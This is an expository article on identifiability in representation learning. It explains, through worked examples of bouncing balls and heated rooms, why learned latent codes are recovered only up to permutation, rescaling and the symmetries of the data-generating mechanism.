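# Why learned latent codes are recovered only up to permutation and rescaling

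## Latent variables and recovery up to a set of transformations

A latent variable is a hidden quantity from which observed data arise. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room, and a photograph depends on where the objects stood. Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover such quantities by training a model on data. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, for instance, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran an algorithm on video of physical systems ranging from elastic double pendulums to flames, without giving it any physics. The algorithm estimated how many variables each system needed and proposed candidate sets.

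More than one set of variables can describe the same motion, so a model may encode all the information about the hidden quantities without returning them in the form a physicist would write down. Often the best attainable result is recovery up to permutation and rescaling, meaning that the learned numbers are the true ones, but in an unknown order and unknown units. This limit comes from symmetry in the process that generates the data. If reordering the items or changing the units leaves that process unchanged, the data provide no basis for choosing one order or unit over another.

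### A video of bouncing balls

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, illustrate the problem with a video of bouncing balls. Suppose there are two balls of equal mass and size, one red and one blue. At any moment each has a horizontal and a vertical position and a horizontal and a vertical velocity, so eight numbers describe the scene. These are the latent variables, and the vector z that collects them is the latent state. (Colour would belong in z too if it varied. Here it stays fixed.)

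The learner receives only images x, which a rendering engine produces from the state z. The generator g maps latents to observations, so x = g(z). Ahuja and colleagues assume that g never maps two different states to the same observation. A single sharp frame would break this assumption, because it looks the same whether a ball is moving left or right. Each observation here therefore consists of two consecutive frames, which together show the velocities.

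A rule m, called the mechanism, maps the state at one time to the state at the next. Between collisions, m moves each ball according to its velocity; when the balls collide, m also changes their velocities.

A learned encoder f runs in the opposite direction to the generator, mapping an observation x to a vector of numbers ẑ = f(x), the latent code. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) describes the ideal encoder as one that undoes the generator, so that the combined map h = f ∘ g (first g, then f) returns the original z. Identifiability theory concerns which other maps h remain possible after training.

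### Reordering and stretching a code

Permutation and rescaling are both matrix multiplications. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries. A diagonal matrix D has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, and multiplying a vector by D multiplies each coordinate by its own constant. None of the constants may be zero, because the original value of that coordinate could not then be recovered.

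Take three of the eight numbers: the red ball is 2 metres up, the blue ball is 5 metres up, and the blue ball's vertical velocity is −1 metre per second. Then z = (2, 5, −1). Let

```
      0  0  1            100   0   0
P  =  1  0  0      D  =    0  10   0
      0  1  0              0   0  -1
```

Applying D first gives (200, 50, 1). The red ball's height is now in centimetres, the blue ball's height is in decimetres, and downward velocity is positive. Applying P then moves the last entry to the front, so PDz = (1, 200, 50). Someone who saw only this code could not tell which number was the velocity or what 200 measured. Each entry still depends on only one latent, because every row of PD has exactly one non-zero entry.

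The other order, DPz, gives (−100, 20, −5). The numbers differ because the constants now multiply different latents, but each entry is still a single latent, moved and rescaled. Across all choices of P and D, the two orders therefore give the same set of possible codes.

### What "identifiable up to" means

In classical statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, stress that this is a property of the model and not of any estimation method. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a program that simulates a coin toss. It draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints heads if the number is positive and tails otherwise. The probability of heads depends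 only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 0.84 both when μ and σ are 1 and when they are 2. A billion tosses would give a very precise estimate of the ratio but no further information about μ. This is because a rescaling such as doubling the hidden number never changes its sign, and the program reports only the sign.

Exact recovery fails often enough that researchers use a relaxed definition. Fix a set A of invertible transformations of the latent state. In the version that Ahuja and colleagues give, the latents are identifiable up to A if every admissible encoder equals the true inverse of the generator followed by some transformation a in A:

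f = a ∘ g⁻¹

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) write the same condition as f ∘ g = h, where h is in the permitted set A. If A contains only permutations, the encoder recovers all eight numbers for the two balls, but in an unpredictable order.

The definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Ahuja and colleagues consider only encoders and decoders that together reproduce every image exactly. They concede that this is a strong assumption, but adopt it to isolate the problems that remain once reconstruction is solved. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, likewise define indeterminacy as what no amount of empirical evidence can settle. The ambiguity therefore differs from estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow.

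A bound that Klindt and colleagues prove has both in one formula. They study LeJEPA, a training method that pulls together the codes of related views, such as neighbouring video frames, while holding the overall distribution of codes to a standard Gaussian. If the latents are Gaussian too, a perfectly trained encoder gives h(z) = Qz, where Q is an unknown rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For an imperfectly trained encoder, some Q exists for which the mean squared distance between h(z) and Qz is at most

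k + (ε + k)², with k = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is how far the training loss is above its minimum, ε measures how far the covariance of the codes is from the identity matrix, and ρ is the correlation between the two views. With ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.025. As training improves, δ, ε and the bound approach zero, but Q remains unknown.

The word "identifiable" can also refer to two separate claims, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Structural identifiability means that the code matches the latents that generated the data. Statistical identifiability means that training the same model again gives the same code. Both claims hold only up to some set of transformations, and Nelson and colleagues also allow a small tolerance, since real models never fit perfectly. Structural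 identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two runs produce f₁ = a₁ ∘ g⁻¹ and f₂ = a₂ ∘ g⁻¹, then f₁ = (a₁ ∘ a₂⁻¹) ∘ f₂, and for all the sets in the table below, a₁ ∘ a₂⁻¹ belongs to the same set as a₁ and a₂. The converse does not hold, because two runs can produce matching codes that distort the true latents in the same way.

### From mild to severe ambiguity

The sets of transformations in the literature range from harmless to so broad that recovery up to them reveals almost nothing about the latent variables. The table shows the result of applying one transformation from each set to the code z = (z₁, z₂, z₃) = (2, 5, −1).

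| Set of transformations | An example | What happens to a single axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | (z₁, z₂, z₃) = (2, 5, −1) | It keeps its place, direction, unit and zero point |
| Signed permutation | (−z₃, z₁, z₂) = (1, 2, 5) | It may change places and point the other way |
| Permutation and rescaling | (−z₃, 100z₁, 10z₂) = (1, 200, 50) | Its unit may change as well |
| Permutation, rescaling and offset | (−z₃, 100z₁ + 30, 10z₂) = (1, 230, 50) | Its zero point may shift too |
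| Permutation and a separate nonlinear function on each coordinate | (z₃³, z₁³, z₂³) = (−1, 8, 125) | It stretches unevenly but still follows one latent |
| Any invertible linear map | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂, z₁ + z₃) = (7, −3, 1) | It becomes a weighted sum of latents |
| Any invertible map | (z₁ + z₂², z₂ + z₃², z₃) = (27, 6, −1) | It can become any curved mixture of latents |

Xi and Bloem-Reddy use the term strong identifiability to mean that each observation has a unique latent code. They show that this is possible even with flexible nonlinear generators, though the earlier results they survey all leave some ambiguity in the code.

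Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) write a signed permutation in *DSReg* as ẑᵢ = sᵢ z_π(i), where π is a permutation and each sᵢ is 1 or −1. Nelson and colleagues regard this much ambiguity as generally impossible to resolve, because there is no reasonable way to specify the latents' order or directions. For example, an object's horizontal coordinate could run from left to right or from right to left. The set of signed permutations is finite, with 2⁸ × 8! members (a little over ten million) for the eight numbers of the two balls, whereas rescaling allows a continuum. Units don't affect the comparison in Zheng and colleagues' setting because the true latents and the learned coordinates all have unit variance.

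An offset matters where the zero point is a convention, as with temperature. A temperature in degrees Fahrenheit is 1.8 times the temperature in degrees Celsius, plus 32. *Meta-iLaD* (2026), which concerns learning dynamics across varied environments, guarantees recovery of the hidden variable that describes the environment up to a scale and an offset. An offset can also occur without a change of unit. Ahuja and colleagues prove recovery up to an offset alone in one result, and up to a permutation, sign flips and an offset in another.

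Joshi and colleagues illustrate the step from rescaling to nonlinear functions with an electric circuit whose latents are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The code (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) differs from the true latents only by rescaling. The code (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) applies a different nonlinear function to each latent, which does not preserve equal spacing. Cubing, for example, turns heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres into 1, 8 and 27, so a difference of one unit in the code represents different changes in height at different points on the axis. Each coordinate still keeps its latent's values in order or completely reverses them, because a continuous invertible function of one variable either rises throughout or falls throughout.

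Both circuit codes keep one latent per coordinate, a property with several names. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) defines disentanglement as this property. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call it component-wise identifiability in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) calls it element-identifiability and treats recovery up to scale and permutation as a stronger form. Li and colleagues also describe a weaker version for blocks, in which groups of coordinates can be permuted and an arbitrary invertible map can act within each group. In the video, that would leave one block for each ball, with the ball's position and velocity mixed inside it.

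A linear mixture breaks the one-to-one correspondence between learned coordinates and latent variables. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without disturbing a nearby knife. If one learned coordinate mixes the two positions, changing it moves both objects. The rotations that LeJEPA leaves undetermined are a subset of the linear maps, and they mix the variables just as thoroughly. Rotating the two balls' heights (2, 5) clockwise by 45 degrees gives roughly (4.95, 2.12), and neither number is the height of a ball.

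Treating linear mixing as worse than nonlinear stretching is partly a judgement, since neither set of transformations contains the other. A linear map cannot cube a coordinate, and a function applied to each coordinate separately cannot add two latents together. Researchers who want to read or adjust one variable at a time have good reason to consider mixing worse. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) treats it that way, adding assumptions to replace a linear ambiguity with a permutation and a nonlinear function on each coordinate. For some other purposes, a rotation is harmless. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the rotated code gives the same actions at the same cost if the cost function does not change under rotation. Cubing the coordinates would distort the distances that such costs depend on.

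In the bottom row of the table, the only constraint on the code is that it loses no information. The 2025 review notes that for any invertible map k, g(z) = g(k⁻¹(k(z))), so the latents k(z) with the generator g ∘ k⁻¹ produce exactly the same observations as z with g. Ahuja and colleagues point out that an ordinary autoencoder is in this position, since its only task is to reproduce its input. Its code may completely determine both balls' positions and velocities without any coordinate having a meaning by itself.

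### Equivariance and invariance

A model's position in the table depends on the symmetries of the process that generated the data. A function is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then transforming the output. It is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged.

Let m be a rule that lifts both balls by one metre, so that m(2, 5) = (3, 6), and let a be the transformation that swaps the two entries. Swapping first and lifting second gives (5, 2) and then (6, 3). Lifting first and swapping second gives (3, 6) and then (6, 3). The results agree, so m is equivariant to the swap, meaning that a ∘ m = m ∘ a. Swapping the input entries swaps the output entries. The mean height, however, is 3.5 metres for both (2, 5) and (5, 2), so it is invariant to the swap.

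Whether a function is equivariant depends on the transformation as well as the function. The same lifting rule is not equivariant to a change from metres to centimetres. Converting first and then adding 1 gives (201, 501), whereas lifting first and then converting gives (300, 600). The results differ because the 1 in the rule is a length in metres. Free flight has no such constant, so it is equivariant to the change of units. A ball at 2 metres with a velocity of 3 metres per second is at 5 metres one second later, and in centimetres, 200 and 300 give 500, which is the same position. Ahuja and colleagues proved that when a learner already has the correct mechanism, the transformations that remain undetermined are exactly the equivariances of that mechanism.

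## Why data cannot remove a mechanism's symmetries

Ahuja and colleagues prove this result in a few lines. They compare the true process that leads from one observation to the next with the learner's model of it, and work out how much the two can differ internally while still producing the same observations.

### The theorem and its proof

Anyone who could invert the generator g could compute the next observation x′ from x by recovering the state, applying the mechanism m and rendering the result:

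x′ = g(m(g⁻¹(x)))

The learner knows m but not g. It looks for an invertible encoder f, with f⁻¹ as the decoder, that makes the same prediction through its own code:

x′ = f⁻¹(m(f(x)))

Suppose the data include every possible observation and its successor. An encoder then fits the data if and only if the two right-hand sides are equal for every x. By the theorem, these encoders are exactly those of the form f = a ∘ g⁻¹, where a is an invertible map that commutes with m.

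The proof has two halves. It starts with any encoder f that fits and defines a = f ∘ g as the map from the true state to the code.

```
f⁻¹ ∘ m ∘ f  =  g ∘ m ∘ g⁻¹         the encoder fits the data
      m ∘ f  =  f ∘ g ∘ m ∘ g⁻¹     apply f to both sides
  m ∘ f ∘ g  =  f ∘ g ∘ m           substitute x = g(z), so g⁻¹ and g cancel
      m ∘ a  =  a ∘ m               write a for f ∘ g
```

Both f and g are invertible, so a is too. By the definition of a, f = a ∘ g⁻¹, so every encoder that fits has the stated form.

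For the other half, take any invertible a that commutes with m and build the encoder f = a ∘ g⁻¹. Its decoder is f⁻¹ = g ∘ a⁻¹.

```
f⁻¹ ∘ m ∘ f  =  g ∘ a⁻¹ ∘ m ∘ a ∘ g⁻¹     insert the definitions
             =  g ∘ a⁻¹ ∘ a ∘ m ∘ g⁻¹     m ∘ a = a ∘ m
             =  g ∘ m ∘ g⁻¹               a⁻¹ and a cancel
```

The encoder applies a, and the decoder undoes it. Because a commutes with m, applying m between these two steps gives the same result as applying m alone. The altered code therefore predicts the same successor as the true one for every observation, including those nobody has collected yet, so more data cannot distinguish the two codes.

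A plain autoencoder is the special case m(z) = z. All invertible maps commute with the identity, so the theorem rules none of them out. The same is true for a video in which nothing moves.

Suppose instead that several mechanisms operate at different times, and that the learner knows each of them and when it applies. The argument above holds for each mechanism, but the encoder is the same throughout, so the same a must commute with all of them. Only the symmetries that the mechanisms share remain. Ahuja and colleagues regard this as an advantage of complex environments. For the bouncing balls, they suggest varying the masses or the gravity, or changing the balls' shape so that they bounce differently.

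### A worked example: two rooms

Consider a kitchen and a bedroom that share a wall. Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of degrees by which each is warmer than the air outside. Every hour, each room keeps 80% of its own excess warmth and gains 10% of its neighbour's, so the next state is Mz with

```
M  =  0.8  0.1
      0.1  0.8
```

If the kitchen is 10 degrees warmer than outside and the bedroom is 20 degrees warmer, the values an hour later are (10, 17). Suppose a learner knows M and has an encoder that lists the bedroom first. M maps its code (20, 10) to (17, 10), which is the correct next state in the swapped order. M also predicts correctly if the unit changes in the same way for both rooms. In Fahrenheit-sized degrees, it maps (18, 36) to (18, 30.6), which is 1.8 times (10, 17).

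Changing the unit for the kitchen alone doesn't work. The code (18, 20) becomes (16.4, 17.8), but the correct next state in those units is (18, 17). The two units have to change together because the 10% that crosses the shared wall must represent the same amount on both sides.

The ambiguity goes beyond a permutation and a common rescaling, because M also commutes with I + 0.5P, where I is the identity matrix and P is the swap. This map adds half of each room's value to the other's, which turns (10, 20) into (20, 25). Applying M then gives (18.5, 22), the same result as mixing the true next state, (10, 17). The mixed code predicts every later observation perfectly, even though neither of its entries is the temperature of a room.

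Because M = 0.8I + 0.1P, it commutes with every matrix of the form αI + βP, and with no others. Each hour, the sum of the two temperatures shrinks to 0.9 of its value and their difference (kitchen minus bedroom) shrinks to 0.7 of its value. A linear map that commutes with M cannot mix quantities that decay at different rates, so it can only rescale the sum and the difference separately. The matrix αI + βP multiplies the sum by α + β and the difference by α − β, and it is invertible as long as neither factor is zero. This leaves two free units, one for the sum and one for the difference, rather than one for each room.

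Even a mechanism as simple as this one may therefore leave ambiguities beyond permutation and rescaling. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) reports the same difficulty for models of hidden factors behind time series. It guarantees recovery up to permutation, rescaling and offset when each factor evolves separately, but the argument fails when the factors influence one another.

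Nonlinear maps add further ambiguity. If s is the sum of the two temperatures and d is their difference, we can replace d with d + |s|^k, where k = log 0.7 / log 0.9, or about 3.39. In an hour s shrinks to 0.9s, so |s|^k shrinks to 0.7 of its value, as d does. The new quantity therefore follows the same law as d, but the code is now a nonlinear mixture of the two temperatures.

### Adding a heater

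Suppose the kitchen also has a heater that adds one degree per hour while it runs, and the learner knows this and the hours in which the heater was on. There are now two known mechanisms, Mz and Mz + b, with b = (1, 0). A matrix A commutes with both only if AM = MA and Ab = b. The first condition requires A = αI + βP, so Ab = (α, β), and the second then gives α = 1 and β = 0. The identity is therefore the only linear map that commutes with both mechanisms. The swap fails because it would move the heater to the bedroom, a change of unit fails because the heater would no longer add one degree, and the mixture fails because it would heat both rooms.

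The curved maps are ruled out as well. If a continuous map a commutes with both mechanisms, then a(y + b) = a(y) + b for every state y, so the displacement a(y) − y is the same at y and at y + b. Because a also commutes with M, the displacement is unchanged by steps of Mb, M²b, and so on. These steps become arbitrarily short and no two are parallel, so combinations of them come arbitrarily close to every state. By continuity, the displacement is a constant vector p. Commuting with M requires Mp = p, and since M shrinks every nonzero vector, p is zero.

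Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general theorem for mechanisms of this type, in which at most a constant offset remains undetermined. They assume that a satisfies a smoothness condition and that the eigenvalues of the matrix M (the decay rates in this example) are all distinct. With d latents, they also require d + 1 different known values of b that together push the state in every direction, and the difference between some two values of b must have a component along every eigenvector of M.

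To see why that last requirement matters, suppose equal heaters run in both rooms, so b = (1, 1). The condition Ab = b then reduces to α + β = 1. The swap satisfies it, and so does every map that preserves the sum and rescales the difference, because the heaters warm both rooms equally and never act on the difference. A second mechanism helps only to the extent that it lacks the symmetries of the first.

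### Imitation: when the learner has to guess the mechanism

In practice nobody hands the learner the exact mechanism. Suppose it knows that a one-degree heater runs in one of the rooms, but not in which. The swapped code fits again, because

P(Mz + b) = M(Pz) + (0, 1)

A learner that has the rooms in the wrong order can also put the heater in the wrong room, so that the two errors cancel. Ahuja and colleagues call this imitation. A mechanism m₂ imitates m₁ if some invertible map a satisfies a ∘ m₁ = m₂ ∘ a. Equivariance is the case where m₂ = m₁. They prove that, when the mechanisms are unknown, the maps left undetermined are exactly those under which every mechanism in use is imitated by some mechanism the learner considers possible. The proof is the one above with m₂ in place of m on the learner's side.

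How much ambiguity returns depends on how much information the learner has about the heater. The table covers the case where the learner still has M and the hours when the heater ran.

| What the learner knows about the heater | Values of b it considers | Linear maps that survive |
|---|---|---|
| It adds one degree per hour to the kitchen | (1, 0) | The identity |
| It adds one degree per hour to one of the rooms | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | The identity and the swap |
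| It warms one of the rooms at an unknown rate | (c, 0) and (0, c), for any c > 0 | A common positive rescaling, with or without the swap |
| Nothing | Any b | Every invertible αI + βP, mixtures included |

In the third row, the learner recovers the temperatures up to permutation and a common rescaling. This requires prior knowledge that the heater acts on a single room. Without it, the learner returns the mixture I + 0.5P and a nonexistent second heater of half the strength.

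If M is unknown too, the learner can replace it with AMA⁻¹ for any invertible A and adjust b to match, so the data cannot rule out any invertible linear map, with or without an offset. Ahuja and colleagues show that no other ambiguity remains if b takes enough different values and their smoothness condition holds. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) reaches the same class of maps for systems that switch between regimes.

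Mechanisms that look different can also fit the same data. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of a learner that considers both addition and multiplication possible. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so exp(2) × exp(3) = exp(5). A learner that sees a process combine 2 and 3 into 5 could therefore equally well describe the hidden quantities as about 7.4 and 20.1, and the process as multiplication.

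A learner that considers every law of motion possible has no protection at all. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, show this for ordinary differential equations, which specify how fast each variable changes in a given state. By the chain rule, any smooth invertible change of variables turns one valid equation into another. One might hope to break the tie by preferring the equation with the fewest terms. Their counterexample is the system

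z₁′ = −z₂ + z₁³ + z₁z₂²  
z₂′ = z₁ + z₁²z₂ + z₂³

where the prime denotes the rate of change. Let u be half the sum of z₁ and z₂, and v half their difference. The same motion then obeys

u′ = v + 2u³ + 2uv²  
v′ = −u + 2u²v + 2v³

Both versions have six terms, so counting terms gives no reason to prefer z₁ and z₂ over their mixtures.

Imitation can therefore become harder when more mechanisms operate, because one map a has to account for all of them. Adding hypothesized mechanisms that never operate can only make imitation easier, and Ahuja and colleagues warn that a flexible neural network makes it very easy.

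A robot's available actions are further mechanisms. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, consider a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. Two models may store the blocks in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions, if they also swap which slot each action affects. If something fixes that correspondence in advance, the slots can no longer be swapped without changing the predictions or decisions, as in the case where the learner knew where the heater stood. Data can fail to rule out rotations for a similar reason. Klindt and colleagues point out that after a rotation of the code, linear dynamics remain linear and Gaussian dynamics remain Gaussian, so a learner that allows all linear Gaussian dynamics will always find a law that fits the rotated code.

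### Mechanisms with noise

Most real processes are partly random. Ahuja and colleagues model this by giving the mechanism a random input U, so that the next state is m(z, U). The learner then has to match the probability distribution of the next observation rather than its exact value. The theorem still holds, except that a(m(z, U)) must now have the same distribution as m₂(a(z), U) for every state z, where m₂ is some mechanism the learner considers possible. They require the generator and the encoder to be smooth in both directions. They also use this version to derive, in a new way, the guarantee for SlowVAE, a method that learns from gradual changes in data such as video.

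Noise can remove symmetries as well as obscure the state. Suppose the heater is off, but every hour draughts add an independent, normally distributed amount to each room's temperature, with the same known variance. A linear symmetry must now preserve the noise distribution as well as commute with M. For A = αI + βP, this means α² + β² = 1 and αβ = 0, which leaves only four maps: the identity, the swap, and their negatives. The mixture I + 0.5P is excluded because it would make the noise in the two coordinates correlated. If the learner doesn't know the variance, it can also rescale both coordinates by the same factor, but the mixtures are still excluded. The draughts therefore remove many of the symmetries that the heater does, but the swap remains because nothing distinguishes the kitchen from the bedroom.

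### Models without a mechanism

Many generative models have no dynamics. They draw a latent z from a probability distribution and pass it through a generator, separately for each observation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy characterise the ambiguity of such models with a theorem that has the same structure as the one for mechanisms, except that the restrictions come from the generators and latent distributions that the model allows.

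Suppose a generator g₁ with latent distribution p₁ produces the same data distribution as a generator g₂ with latent distribution p₂. The map A = g₂⁻¹ ∘ g₁ takes each latent of the first model to the second model's latent for the same observation. Take any region B of the second model's latent space. Its probability under p₂ is the probability that an observation falls in g₂(B). Because the two data distributions are the same, this is also the probability under p₁ of the latents that g₁ sends into g₂(B), which are exactly those that A sends into B. So A turns p₁ into p₂. Conversely, if A turns p₁ into p₂, both models produce the same data distribution, because g₁ = g₂ ∘ A.

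An undetermined map must therefore have the form g₂⁻¹ ∘ g₁ for two generators in the model's class, and it must also turn one permitted latent distribution into another. The model's ambiguity is the set of all maps that meet both conditions.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy illustrate this with two classical models whose generators are both linear, so that only linear maps pass the first test. Factor analysis fixes the latent distribution as a standard Gaussian, which is the same in every direction. The only linear maps that preserve it are rotations and reflections. Rescaling a component fails because it changes the variance. Independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals such as overlapping voices, allows any latent distribution whose components are independent and non-Gaussian. Rotations now generally fail because they make the components dependent. Rescaling passes because the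 latent distribution is no longer fixed, and a rescaled signal has another permitted distribution. This leaves only permutation and rescaling, a result known in the ICA literature since the 1990s.

If neither the generators nor the distributions are meaningfully restricted, the intersection is very large. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), which builds on this framework, describes it in the general case for deep models as the set of all smooth invertible maps with smooth inverses.

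Data from several known environments shrink the intersection as several known mechanisms do. In one of Xi and Bloem-Reddy's examples, two Gaussian latents pass through a linear generator with an unknown offset, and each environment gives the latents a different known mean. One environment leaves every rotation and reflection possible. With two environments, any remaining map must preserve the line between the means, so the only ambiguity left is reflection across that line. With three environments whose means do not lie on one line, no ambiguity remains.

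The two theorems also overlap. Ahuja and colleagues allow any invertible generator in their deterministic results, so the first of the two tests rules out almost nothing, and all the restriction must come from the dynamics. Xi and Bloem-Reddy recast the theorem for noisy mechanisms in their own framework. Their version uses only two time points and doesn't require a smooth generator.

### What fails without each premise

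The proof assumes that the generator g is invertible, since it uses g⁻¹. This assumption fails if the only thermometer in the house reports the average of the two rooms. Its readings shrink to 0.9 of their value each hour whatever the difference between the rooms is, so no encoder can recover that difference. Two consecutive readings from a thermometer in the kitchen alone would determine both temperatures, because the bedroom's warmth affects the kitchen's next reading, just as two frames determine a ball's velocity. Objects that look identical also break invertibility, since exchanging them changes the state but not the image.

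Recovery is harder still when observations take only a few values. If each observation is a yes or a no whose probability depends on z, the data determine only the average of that probability. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider recovery of a continuous latent from discrete observations highly unlikely within their framework. They add that dropping invertibility altogether would require a substantially different theory.

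The learner's encoder has to be invertible too, and sometimes the shape of the state space prevents this. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) describes an attempt to encode motion around a circle as a single number. Any continuous function from the circle to a single number gives two different points the same number, so a neural network can at best succeed on most of the circle.

Perfect reconstruction prevents the code from discarding information. Without a reconstruction requirement, the codes need only follow the mechanism, so that f(x′) = M f(x). An encoder that outputs (0, 0) for every input meets this condition. So does one that outputs the average temperature twice, because M turns (s, s) into 0.9 times (s, s). Neither code preserves the difference between the rooms. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) derive 30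 existing identification results from two similar requirements: the encoder must retain enough information about the input, and its code must respect the known symmetries of the data. However, Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general way to enforce invertibility between spaces of different sizes.

The third premise is that the observations cover the whole space. The equation in the proof holds only at observed states, so a needs to commute with m only there. Suppose a thermostat switches on the kitchen heater when the kitchen is less than 5 degrees warmer than outside, but both rooms were above that threshold in all the recordings. The heater never runs, so the swapped code fits perfectly even though the heater's location is known. The first time the kitchen cools to 4 degrees above the outside temperature while the bedroom is 8 degrees above it, the swapped code predicts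 no heating and gets the next state wrong. More data from the missing region would help here.

Noise can supply this coverage automatically. In *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026), the basic model adds Gaussian noise that can move the state anywhere, so an identity that holds for the observed states extends to all states. A learner that also has to discover what its actions do needs those actions to vary. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) measures how much the actions still vary once the current state is fixed. A strict thermostat would score zero because the temperature alone determines whether the heater runs, so no recording would show the same temperature with the heater on at one time and off at another.

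The premise that the learner knows the mechanism is the hardest to check, because a flexible encoder can compensate for an error in it. Suppose the learner wrongly believes the diagonal entries of M are 0.7 and the others 0.2. Under this assumption, the sum would still shrink to 0.9 of its value each hour, but the difference would shrink to 0.5 of its value instead of 0.7. The encoder can match the assumed rate by raising the size of the difference to the power 1.94 and keeping its sign, since 0.7 to that power is 0.5. A true difference of 4 degrees, which falls to 2.8 after an hour, becomes 14.8 in the code and falls to 7.4. Every prediction is correct even though the code is warped and the assumed mechanism is false. If the code had to be a linear function of the temperatures, no code would fit the assumed mechanism, so the learner could detect the error.

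## Permutation: items with no natural order

To write down the state of the two bouncing balls, we have to list one first, but nothing about the balls determines which. The same is true of particles in a gas, cars on a road, or any other items that obey a common law, so their numbering is only a choice of notation. *SlotFlow* (2025) describes a method for inferring the parameters of several interchangeable components from data. Its estimate gives every relabelling of the components the same probability.

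### Whole blocks move together

If each of k items contributes a block of d numbers, the state has kd coordinates, which can be ordered in (kd)! ways. Relabelling the items produces only k! of these orders, because it moves whole blocks. With four numbers per ball, that is 2 of 40,320 orders for two balls and 24 of about 21 trillion for four balls.

To see why a block cannot come apart, take only the vertical motion and write the state as (red height, red velocity, blue height, blue velocity) = (2, 3, 5, −1). The balls are far enough apart horizontally not to collide, so one second later the state is (5, 3, 4, −1). Exchanging the blocks is a permutation:

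```
      0  0  1  0
P  =  0  0  0  1
      1  0  0  0
      0  1  0  0
```

It turns the first state into (5, −1, 2, 3). The mechanism maps this to (4, −1, 5, 3), which is the correct next state with blue listed first. Exchanging the heights alone gives (5, 3, 2, −1), which the mechanism maps to (8, 3, 1, −1). The correct next state in that order would be (4, 3, 5, −1), so this prediction is wrong.

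The mechanism determines which coordinates belong together, regardless of their names. With only two balls of equal mass and size, a learner could exchange their vertical positions and velocities and leave the horizontal ones alone. The code would then combine the red ball's horizontal motion with the blue ball's vertical motion. Its predictions would still be correct, even through collisions, because this exchange only mirrors the line between the balls and preserves their distance. A third ball removes the ambiguity because the recombined balls would be at the wrong distance from it, so the code would predict collisions at the wrong times.

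### One relabelling per dataset or one per image

Suppose the balls have different colours but obey the same law. Each image then shows which ball is where, so the generator is invertible and the equivariance theorem applies. The mechanism commutes with swapping the two blocks, so a learner may list either ball first.

A continuous encoder must use the same order throughout the dataset. If it listed red first in some images and blue first in others, the code would jump at some point during a gradual change from one scene to the other. If the bounces lose no energy, a discontinuous encoder could list red first in low-energy videos and blue first in high-energy ones and still predict every frame, since no video crosses from one group to the other. With a continuous encoder, checking the order in one image determines the order in all the others.

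If both balls are blue, exchanging them no longer changes the image, so the generator is invariant, with g(Pz) = g(z) for every relabelling P. Each image then corresponds to k! different state vectors. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) point out in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* that almost all identifiability proofs rule out this case by assuming an invertible generator.

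An encoder still has to output its numbers in some order, and that order can differ from image to image. For example, an encoder might list the lower ball first, as (height, velocity, height, velocity). If ball A rises from 2 metres to 6 while ball B stays at 5, the first axis climbs from 2 to 5 and stays there, because it gives A's height until the balls are level and B's height afterwards. The third axis stays at 5 until the balls are level and then climbs to 6. Neither axis follows the same ball throughout, although every height in the code is correct for one of the balls.

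| | Balls of different colours | Look-alike balls |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging two balls | changes the image | leaves the image unchanged |
| State vectors that fit one image | 1 | k! |
| Order in a continuous encoder's code | the same in every image | can differ from image to image |
| Pairing axes with objects | once for the dataset | separately for each image |

### Why the code has to jump

Mansouri and colleagues use four identical balls at the corners of a square to illustrate a further difficulty. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees moves each ball to the next corner and reproduces the original image. An encoder whose only input is the image must therefore output the same list before and after the rotation. But if each entry had followed its ball smoothly, it would now describe the next corner, so at some angle the entries must jump from one ball to another.

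*FSPool* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2019) makes this argument and calls it the responsibility problem. The proof needs only two points, on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1. Half a turn swaps the points, so the set is the same as at the start and the list must be too. Somewhere during the turn, the two list entries exchange points, and each entry jumps by the diameter of 2, however small the rotation that triggers the jump.

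When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard autoencoder on rotating polygons, its outputs for four-point polygons showed the predicted jump. With more than eight points, the network produced the same polygon for every input.

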